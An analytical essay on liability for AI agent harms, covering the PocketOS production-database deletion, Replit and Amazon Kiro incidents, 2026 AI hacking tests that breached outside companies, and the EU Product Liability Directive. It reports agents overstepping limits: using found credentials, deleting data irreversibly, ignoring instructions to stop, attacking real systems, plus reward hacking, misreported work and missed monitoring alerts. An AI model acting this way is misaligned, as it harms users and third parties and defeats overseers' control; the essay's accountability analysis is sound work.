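The agent's later reply is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model answers a question about its own actions as it answers any other, by producing a likely continuation of the text it is given. Here that text would have included the agent's rules, its recent actions and a question from a user who had just lost his data. An apology that matches each rule to a breach is a likely continuation of that text, whether or not it describes what led to the deletion. The model may have come up with the "guess" about staging afterwards because it would explain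 the events. Any reasoning the agent wrote out before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane published only the command and the later reply.

The reply cites one rule that doesn't fit the deletion. The rule forbids destructive commands in git, the program that programmers use to track changes to code, unless the user requests them, but a call to Railway is not a git command. Someone reading the rule more strictly might conclude that nobody had written a rule about hosting accounts.

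Anthropic's tests give further reason for doubt. The system card for Opus 4.6 reports that versions from partway through training sometimes misreported the output of tools or claimed to have used tools that had failed. In one comparison using real conversations, the released model was more likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to misrepresent how much work it had completed, although a second test found the opposite.

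For this reason, The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details with caution. Apologies from agents are also not unusual. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

Railway independently confirmed the command the agent ran, the kind of token it used and where it found the token, so the case against each company does not depend on the confession.

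### The case against each company

When Anthropic's model ran into a credential problem, it used a token that nobody had given it for that purpose to delete a disk. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour before release. When the model needed to log in to GitHub during internal use, it searched for a token, found one that it had identified as someone else's, and used it without permission. Another time, it found a Slack token and used curl to post a message from its user's account. It also shut down all of a user's processes because one seemed broken. Anthropic described some of this as "reckless measures to complete tasks".

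In Anthropic's defence, it disclosed all of this, and Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the most relevant test, which had more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios. Opus 4.6 was more cautious in those that involved destructive actions, including "nuking data volumes". But Opus 4.5 graded the results, and a model that does better on average can still cause rare disasters. The disclosure was useful mainly to Cursor, which could design its product around the model's known habits. Nobody can expect a small rental-software company to read a system card of more than 100 pages before it fixes a staging server. Crane said little against Anthropic and promised to write separately about the model's share of the responsibility.

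Cursor connected the model to PocketOS's files and to a command line. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might harm production systems. He also lists earlier failures. In December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee later admitted there was a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

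Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about the deletion. Cursor could argue that "can stop" does not mean it stops everything, and that customers choose how much the agent may do without approval. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS used Plan Mode or let commands run automatically, which is the most important fact missing from the public accounts. If PocketOS had switched the approvals off, it bears much of the blame, but if Cursor let such a command through by default, its advertising was misleading. In either case, the command would have been easy to catch because it contained the word `volumeDelete`, a token and the address of a hosting company, and no attacker was trying to disguise it.

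PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it. An agent that can read a computer's files and run commands can effectively do anything that any token on the computer permits, whatever its user meant to allow. The company also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Computing reported that many users on X thought user error was as much to blame as Cursor and Railway.

Crane has a good defence on the token, because Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made the token with the widest permissions the easiest to create. Crane's defence on the backups is weaker. He called Railway's use of the word "backups" deeply misleading, but the warning he quoted was in the documentation before the deletion, and other businesses could not operate without the data PocketOS held.

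Railway's API erased a production volume immediately on a single request. But when someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could cancel the deletion during that time. Railway had not extended this soft delete to the API.

All four companies could have prevented or reduced the loss.

| Company | Cheapest fix | Likely effect on 24 April | Main limit |
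|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Train the model to ask before it uses a token it found | The agent would probably have asked first | Training lowers the odds of a mistake but cannot rule it out |
| Cursor | Ask the user before a command sends a token to an outside service | A person could have stopped the call | Users may approve without reading |
| PocketOS | Keep a daily copy of the database with another company | PocketOS would have lost at most a day's data | The service would still have gone down |
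| Railway | Apply the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the API | PocketOS could have undone the deletion itself | Somebody has to notice within 48 hours |

Railway was probably the cheapest cost avoider. Within days of the incident, it extended the deletion delay to the API, which protects every customer no matter who or what calls the API. An outside backup would also have been cheap for PocketOS, but every other customer would have to think of it and set one up separately.

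Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggested typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that. He also suggested approval by text message, which would work but would stop scripts that legitimately delete volumes unattended. A soft delete would let those scripts keep working.

Soft deletes have drawbacks. In *Volume ID*, a post on Railway's support forum, chloedaly (2026) complained that a volume marked for deletion in July was still attached to a service and prevented a new volume from replacing it. The customer had a full backup and only wanted the old volume gone. The deletion delay or a separate bug may have caused the problem, but either way the inconvenience was small compared with losing a database.

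### Railway's defence

Abdelwahab wrote that the agent's request "was authenticated, and our API honored it", as it would have honoured a command from a person or a deployment script. This is accurate, but those who hold the API responsible draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that the API was unsafe for every caller.

The forum already had an example from 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported that two volumes attached to the same location had stopped a database from starting. The customer deleted one of them with `volumeDelete`, discovered that it held the production data, and asked for any snapshot that Railway might have. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, that this was stated in the API documentation, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard.

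Railway's staff therefore knew, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, that this call had destroyed a customer's live data. Crane reports that when he told Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, what had happened, Cooper said it "1000% shouldn't be possible". The employee on the forum had just told another customer that the API was designed to work this way.

Railway has a partial defence because it warned programmers in its documentation that a deletion was permanent. But antjanlaban knew that the call would delete a volume and was mistaken about which one. A warning about permanence does little to prevent such a mistake, whereas a soft delete lets the customer reverse it. Railway evidently understood that people make such mistakes, since it had built the delay for dashboard users.

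Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps off-site copies for every customer, but the employee in the forum exchange did not offer one, even though the customer had asked for it. The thread does not show whether the customer eventually got the data back. Perhaps the employee didn't know that the copies could be used to restore data, or perhaps Railway only tried to do so after Crane's post had attracted attention.

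Railway soon stopped relying on the defence. Its *Changelog #0288*, which announced the new delay, opens by saying that "one curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". It adds that the delay protects customers against a runaway script as well as an overeager agent, so Railway in effect accepted that the old behaviour was wrong for scripts too.

### What the agent added

The same announcement supports the opposing view that models share the responsibility. Railway described the danger as greater "when an agent is the one firing it off", because people hesitate before a bad command and an agent calls the next tool. In Abdelwahab's experience, agents work faster than people, take more steps, and act in ways less closely tied to the task they were given. They often fail to distinguish production from staging. After a mistake, they tend to carry on, which may make the damage worse,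 while a person tends to stop and ask for help.

These differences would increase the number of requests, the share that are unsafe and the loss from each mistake, which are all the factors in expected loss that depend on the caller. However, Railway offered no measurements, and it benefits if people see agents as what was new about the incident. Its claim about human hesitation is also hard to reconcile with the 13 April deletion.

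The circumstances of the two calls are better evidence. The customer on 13 April had decided to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, a common human error. The agent was working on a staging task that required no deletion. To reach the same API call, it had to decide that deleting a volume would solve a credential problem, look for a token, and use one that PocketOS had created for something else. A human programmer could do all this, but few would, and an employer would probably treat it as serious misconduct. Anthropic and Cursor therefore supplied an agent that could call `volumeDelete` during tasks in which a person rarely would. They also lack the excuse Google had in 2005, that its Web Accelerator only followed links, because this agent requested a deletion by name.

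Railway shares responsibility despite the agent's behaviour, because it was inviting agents to use its platform. According to Crane, Railway promoted its MCP server on 23 April, the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab confirms that agents had been building on Railway "for a while". Railway therefore had reason to check whether its old interfaces were safe for agents.

Crane also criticised the MCP server for using the same permissions as the API. Abdelwahab describes a safer design, in which users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent can reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file on the user's computer. He claims that because the tools are predefined, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is too strong, since an agent can still call a permitted tool at the wrong moment. The agent on 24 April did not use the MCP server,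 and the server's safeguards do not protect users while an agent can find an old token and bypass them.

Railway changed less about tokens than about deletions. Abdelwahab admitted that the "path of least resistance" had given PocketOS more access than it needed, and he promised to make the access levels clearer to users. He did not announce the kind of token PocketOS needed, one that could manage domains but not delete volumes. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators forbid certain actions across a team, but at the time of the post it had no rule against deletion. Its two rules were about exposing services to the public internet.

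### Replit and Amazon

Four companies could blame one another for the PocketOS deletion. Disputes look different when a single company owns several of the layers.

Replit, which sells a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent, supplied both the agent and the database in a July 2025 incident. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application on the platform. SaaStr reported that the agent deleted a production database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to change nothing, but he had no way to enforce this. He had not realised that the development and live versions of his application shared one database.

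According to Fortune (2025), the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then did. Because the agent was wrong about something so easy to check, its account of its own panic is weak evidence. Its mistake could also have left the data lost, since Lemkin might have given up. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement next time.

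Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV (2025). In the posts that Fortune and NDTV quote, he blamed neither Lemkin nor the model. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, this change was being tested and would reach all users within weeks. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the function's documentation, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

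Masad had fewer excuses than the companies in the PocketOS case, because Replit provided both the agent and the database and had not put a barrier between them. He also had the power to fix the problem where that was easiest. The agent had disregarded eleven instructions, and Replit responded mainly by changing what the agent could access. SaaStr welcomed this but noted that customers still could not truly enforce a freeze on changes to their code.

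Amazon owned at least as many layers and gave a very different explanation. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

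Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

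Amazon's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Excessive permissions explain why the deletion could go ahead, but not why Kiro attempted it, and the rebuttal does not address the report that Kiro chose to do so. The two accounts can therefore both be true. The evidence for each is thin, since the newspaper relied on unnamed employees, while Amazon sells Kiro and has published no log of the incident. Amazon's explanation does not fully support its words "not AI". A person could have caused the same damage, but, as with Railway's defence, this does not show that a person would have done so as often.

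The rebuttal also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the rebuttal had denied only that it affected AWS.

Amazon tightened its controls after the December disruption, for example by requiring a second person to review access to production systems. In March 2026 it issued another rebuttal, this time about outages on its shopping site. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates the rebuttal to 11 March. Amazon wrote that only one of those incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI: an engineering team had made a mistake, and Amazon's systems had let the effects spread too far. This explanation is more useful than user error alone, because engineers will make mistakes and Amazon's systems should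 contain them.

In the AWS disruption, the "user" was an Amazon employee, so Amazon bore the loss whether or not it called the cause "user error". If a customer had given Kiro the same excessive permissions, Amazon could have cited "user error" as a reason for the customer to bear the loss.

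## Breaches of outside companies during AI tests in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets. Unlike PocketOS, Lemkin and Amazon, the breached companies had never given the models access to their systems.

### Who held which role

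The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the tests.

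The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more cases on 4 August, and Meta confirmed one the next day. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the victim's internal systems.

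| Disclosed in 2026 | Model developer | Who ran the test environment | What the models reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face and accounts on other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Irregular, a contractor | Three organisations |
| 4 August | OpenAI | Irregular | One website |
| 4 August | OpenAI and another developer | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Outside accounts and services |
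| 5 August | Meta | Irregular | One company |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, integrator and deployer. Where Irregular ran the test environment, it was the integrator, while the developer supplied the model and used the results. The victims had none of these roles. Hugging Face had a business relationship with OpenAI but had not agreed to be a target, and the smaller companies may never have heard of Irregular.

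### Misaligned models or misconfigured tests

OpenAI says more about its models' behaviour than Anthropic or Meta does. It calls the agents' strategies misaligned and says a main cause was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. The agents were looking for test answers and rarely gave up, although no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. They also adopted goals from one another. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", while others refused to take part.

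This explanation traces the breach to OpenAI's own actions. The company found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run and that training then reinforced it, which may have contributed to the breach. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards that its customers' products have. In a test it built later, the standard ChatGPT program and system prompt made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

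OpenAI had warnings before the breach. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a worse incident in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. These warnings are the best evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the breach, whether or not the model was also responsible.

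Anthropic calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the program around the model). The prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but because of a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular, it did. Claude mistook the real companies for part of the exercise.

The misconfiguration is a good explanation of how the attacks began and why the damage was possible, but a weaker one of why they continued. Like Amazon's "user error", it leaves out part of what the agent did. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. An internal research model did stop once it reached the same conclusion about a different target. Anthropic concedes that in the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to lengths at which a human participant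 would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. Anthropic also cautions that three uncontrolled incidents are not a basis for ranking the models.

Claude's false belief also does little to excuse Anthropic, because Anthropic supplied it. Similarly, a stuntman has an excuse for breaking a shop's window if a film company wrongly told him the shop was part of the set, but the company doesn't.

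Meta's explanation was the shortest. In a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses". Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement brief and vague. In it, Meta did not explain what it had done to check the environment before a model was told to hack targets inside it. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that misconfigurations with such partners are "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

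### What the contractor could have prevented

Irregular, the contractor, admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it unintentionally left internet access on and, through "human oversight", gave a fictional target the name of a real domain. It adds that the model's instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses. Anthropic says that its prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. Both can be true, because giving an agent its target's addresses does not forbid it from looking elsewhere. Either company could have told Claude that everything else was forbidden, and Anthropic thinks this would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

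Instructions like these can still leave gaps. In the AISI tests, the prompt listed the permitted networks and several off-limits systems. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not explained how they could use it. It counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, AISI found that no harm had occurred.

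Irregular was well placed to prevent the breaches in its own environment, since one correction there protected customers across three developers' tests. It learned of the problem from Anthropic on 27 July and told OpenAI two days later. In its defence, Irregular says the breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that the logs are full of attacks by design. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that monitoring for breaches like these is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Rarity is also a poor defence for anyone who runs many tests. Anthropic's six runs were about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed, and they still reached three organisations.

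Irregular describes the disclosures as one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each incident came from a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared cause does not make several attacks one incident. The count matters to the victims because each has its own loss, even if the same mistake caused several.

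The developers still share responsibility. They chose the contractor, handed over models with reduced safeguards, and could have watched the runs themselves. Anthropic accepts that both sides could have checked the internet connection beforehand and monitored the logs during the tests. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to repairing its tests but does not offer anyone compensation.

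### Access that nobody granted

Evidence from the breached companies gives some support to the argument that the API is responsible. Hugging Face reported that it had fixed the "root vulnerability" in its own handling of datasets. In a later timeline, quoted by skybrian, it conceded that "a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws". The weaknesses in Anthropic's incidents were simpler and included weak passwords. All of these systems were unsafe before any model found them, and repairing them also keeps out criminals.

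The argument explains who is responsible much less well here than in the PocketOS case. According to its second half, the system that gave the model access is at fault, but the victims gave it none. PocketOS could have kept its token away from the agent. A company that does not know an agent exists cannot apply least privilege to it, because it has given the agent no permissions to narrow. It can only try to avoid exploitable flaws, which no company always manages to do.

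The agents also searched for targets. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 before it compromised one. If, for illustration, 1 in 1,000 systems had a flaw that a model could easily exploit, a search of 9,000 would find nine on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. Each owner can make its own system less likely to be one of those found, but only the party running the search can stop it. In the expected-loss formula, that party controls the number of requests and most of the unsafe share.

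Stolen or exposed credentials make it harder to tell whether access was granted or taken. OpenAI's agents used credentials that Hugging Face's users had carelessly left on the public internet, but finding a credential does not give anyone permission to use it. The PocketOS deletion is an intermediate case because the company had given the agent access to its files but had never given it the hosting token for that task.

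A weakness in the victim's system should reduce the intruder's responsibility when it hides what is off limits. In 2005, Google could argue that websites had mislabelled the delete links its Web Accelerator followed. An agent that opens a private document published by mistake has a similar excuse, at least until the contents show that the document is private. An agent that has to guess a password or work around a check has no such excuse, because even a weak password shows that the owner wants to keep people out.

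Irregular noted that the real domain "lacked several common security practices" and argued that the incident therefore shows little about any model's capabilities or behaviour. It is probably right about capabilities, since breaching an easy target is little evidence of skill. But the incident can still show how a model behaves once it realises that a target is real, because that behaviour does not depend on how well the target is secured.

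The security weakness can matter more in a dispute between a victim and its own customers. A firm that stores other people's data owes them reasonable protection, and The Indian Express lists the breached company among those that plaintiffs might sue. Such a claim need not reduce the developer's share of liability, because the breached company could claim against the developer in turn. A victim might also fairly bear some of the extra damage if it ignored a clear alarm. However, the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, and nobody has shown that they ignored such an alarm.

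### Hugging Face's decision not to sue

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said he does not plan to sue OpenAI. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on his CNN interview, gives two reasons: cooperation matters more to him, and his company of about 200 people neither has the resources for long litigation against the largest developers nor wants it. He instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and, according to TechSpot, $100 million in computing power for work on defences.

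His decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI owed nothing. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue worried about a world full of attacks by agents whose makers are not "accountable for them". He compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people trust to run unsupervised but which can still leak, and attributed the breach to engineers' mistakes. The comparison fits better if the dishwasher leaks into someone else's flat. The neighbour downstairs did not buy or load the machine, and would expect its owner to pay for the damaged ceiling. The owner might then seek compensation from the manufacturer, but in this case OpenAI both made and ran the agents.

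Delangue wanted the records so that outsiders could distinguish a human mistake from a system mistake or an AI mistake. The excerpts from the agents' reasoning and messages in OpenAI's August reports help with that, but the reports don't point to only one kind of mistake. The excerpts show agents knowingly exceeding their task, while the timeline shows people letting the tests go on.

Schneier thought the breach would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The victim's flaws and the agents' actions would have been the same, so his example suggests that the reaction was mild partly because of whose model it was.

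Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reported on 30 September that a lawsuit over the breach claims "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit. US computer-intrusion law requires intent, which is hard to prove when no person directed the attack, so The Indian Express expects most civil claims to rely on negligence and on whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer that breached an outside company in July 2026 could try to argue that nobody had expected it, but that argument will be much harder to make about the next breach.

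### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed both the system and the model. It isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted their internet access, and required that its more capable models' reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to stay within their permissions when they find exposed credentials. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

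It also changed its staff procedures, with clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Model training could not have fixed the decision on 27 June to let a suspicious run continue.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans mostly to change the system, with more monitoring, better investigation tools and stricter checks on contractors. But it also promised more training to address the behaviour of Mythos 5, and that promise is in some tension with its view that the failure was mainly operational. Irregular disabled the affected test and promised to recheck fictional names before each run and to agree each test's setup with its customers in writing. Meta said it was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta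 AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

OpenAI also said it would review the terms on which outsiders test its models, including who may approve internet access or lowered safeguards and when a test must stop. Those terms could specify in advance which company must monitor the logs. But they would bind only the developer and the tester, so a company that an agent breaks into could not rely on them unless the law gave it its own claim.

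## European Union law on defective software and its components

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product even if they have no contract with that manufacturer, and it covers software. Only natural persons can claim, so the directive would not have helped the companies that AI models broke into in 2026. But a consumer whose AI agent destroys her private files can claim compensation from the integrator, and possibly from the model developer and the API provider too.

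### Where and when the directive applies

An EU directive requires member states to change their own laws, and people sue under those laws. Article 22 of the Product Liability Directive set a deadline of 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve other states had drafts. One of them, Germany, published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

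Other states were much further behind. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain in late October as still at an early stage. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), from the same day, found no published draft in Ireland, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline.

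These delays matter because a person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A consumer in a country that has missed the deadline has to rely on its older law or claim against the state for the delay. The courts must interpret the older law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

The new rules cover products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. Article 2(1) originally read "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the date to 8 December.

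Products released before the new directive applies stay under the 1985 directive, which has no rule on lost data. An update can change a software product's release date, because the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, Article 4(18) counts a modification as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also adds or increases a hazard. An update that lets an old chatbot delete files would probably qualify, while a routine bug fix would not.

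### Strict liability and the test of defectiveness

Liability under the directive is strict, meaning that a manufacturer owes compensation for the damage its defective product causes even if no one was negligent. The claimant still has to show that the product was defective.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". Courts judge this by the expectations of the public at large, not those of the particular claimant. They must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn, the effect of other products that people are likely to use with it, and cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety.

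The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, help courts interpret the rules but do not create new ones. Under recital 31, foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when they are not concentrating, so an AI agent's maker should expect vague instructions. Under the same recital, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and a weakness in cybersecurity can itself be a defect.

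Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. A consumer harmed by one model could not win just by pointing to a competitor that resisted the same attack, as two models did in the concert-ticket tests. Similarly, adding a soft delete to an API does not by itself prove that the old interface was defective. Such comparisons can still help a court decide how much safety people may now expect.

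The test applies to each product separately, so several products can be defective in the same accident. It does not require identifying a single root cause or the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply.

### Products, components and related services

Article 4(1) lists software as a product. Recital 13 extends this to software that customers use over the internet and counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. But information is not a product. Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt*, a report on Austria's draft law, explains that a chatbot's incorrect answer is not enough by itself for a claim.

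A component can be any item, tangible or not, that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. It can also be a "related service", which Article 4(3) defines as a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. Services not tied to a product in this way fall outside the directive.

Article 8(1) makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable for damage from a defective component if the component was added under that manufacturer's control. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. Under Article 4(5), control includes authorising or consenting to a component's connection. A manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component (Recital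 18). The law therefore treats an assistant sold with a built-in link to a storage service differently from one to which the user adds the link.

Article 2(2) exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If an integrator builds such a library into a commercial product, recital 15 allows claims for the library's defects against the integrator but not against the library's developers. It is sensible for the integrator to bear the loss, since the developers can be volunteers with no income from the software, and this gives integrators a reason to check what they use.

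### The deleted photo archive

Suppose a consumer in Germany buys a new AI assistant in 2027 and tells it to "remove the duplicates" from her family's photos. The assistant has a built-in connection to a cloud storage company. Nobody has attacked the system, but the model writes a call to delete the whole archive, the integrator's program sends it without asking her, and the storage company's API permanently erases 15,000 photos.

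The integrator is the easiest party to hold liable. It made the finished product, and people can reasonably expect an assistant not to erase an archive when they ask it to remove duplicates. Blaming the model would not help the integrator, because it chose the model and is liable under Article 8(1) for defective components under its control. Its best defence would be the consumer's own conduct, since a court may reduce or refuse compensation under Article 13(2) if the injured person was partly at fault. That defence would be strong if the consumer had approved the deletion after seeing a clear message that the assistant was about to delete all 15,000 photos. It would be weaker if she had approved hundreds of trivial requests and the important one looked the same.

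The claim against the model developer is less certain. The model is almost certainly a component, whether a court regards it as software or as a related service, but the consumer must also show that the model itself was defective. Every current model sometimes chooses the wrong action, and no court has yet decided how many such errors the public has to accept. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on the German technology site ifun.de, also predicts that courts will have to settle when software errors justify compensation.

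The developer can also argue that the integrating system is the root cause, using a defence for component makers. Article 11(1)(f) frees the developer from liability if it proves that the finished product's defect came from that product's design or from the integrator's instructions. Suppose the model's only information about a deletion tool was the integrator's description, "tidy up a folder". The developer could show that the integrator had made the mistake likely. The defence would be harder to use if the description had said that deletion was permanent and the integrator's prompt had told the model to ask first. Even then, the developer could argue that a well-designed product would have used code to require confirmation before deleting.

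Article 11(1)(e) offers another defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It probably would not help the developer much, since developers describe destructive mistakes and successful prompt injections in their own system cards. A known defect does not qualify just because it is hard to remove, so David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved does not support this defence, though a court might consider that view when deciding what the public can expect. Finland will not allow the defence, according to Reed Smith.

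The storage company could be liable too. Because the assistant came with the connection built in, the storage service is probably a component or related service under the integrator's control. Whether the service is defective depends partly on the other products that people will foreseeably use with it, and a company that lets AI assistants connect to its service can foresee wrong deletions. If the company keeps photos for thirty days after a customer deletes them on its website but erases them at once when they are deleted through the API, the consumer has a good argument that the API was less safe than people may expect. Railway's defence, that the request was authenticated, would not settle whether the API's design was safe enough.

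If the consumer had added the connection herself, the integrator would probably not be liable for defects in the storage service. She could still claim against the storage company if its service is itself a product, as recital 36 allows. Whether it is a product may be difficult to decide, because the directive covers software supplied over the internet but not services as such, and cloud storage has features of both.

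### What she has to prove

Article 10(1) requires the consumer to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. She may have only an empty folder, while the companies hold the logs. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also presume some of what she must prove.

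| What the consumer shows | What the court presumes | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as required | A defect | 10(2)(a) |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | 10(2)(b) |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | A defect | 10(2)(c) |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | A causal link | 10(3) |
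| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | 10(4) |

Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An assistant that deletes every photo when told to remove duplicates looks similar, at least if the archive contained few duplicates. The integrator might argue that the instruction was ambiguous, but that argument would be much stronger if the user had said "clean up my photos".

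The presumption for excessively difficult cases would help the claimant if the malfunction were less obvious. Under Recital 48, she should not have to explain how an AI system works or how that makes her case hard to prove. She would still have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely. Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording for this rule. Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that, because Article 3 generally forbids national laws that are stricter or more lenient than the directive.

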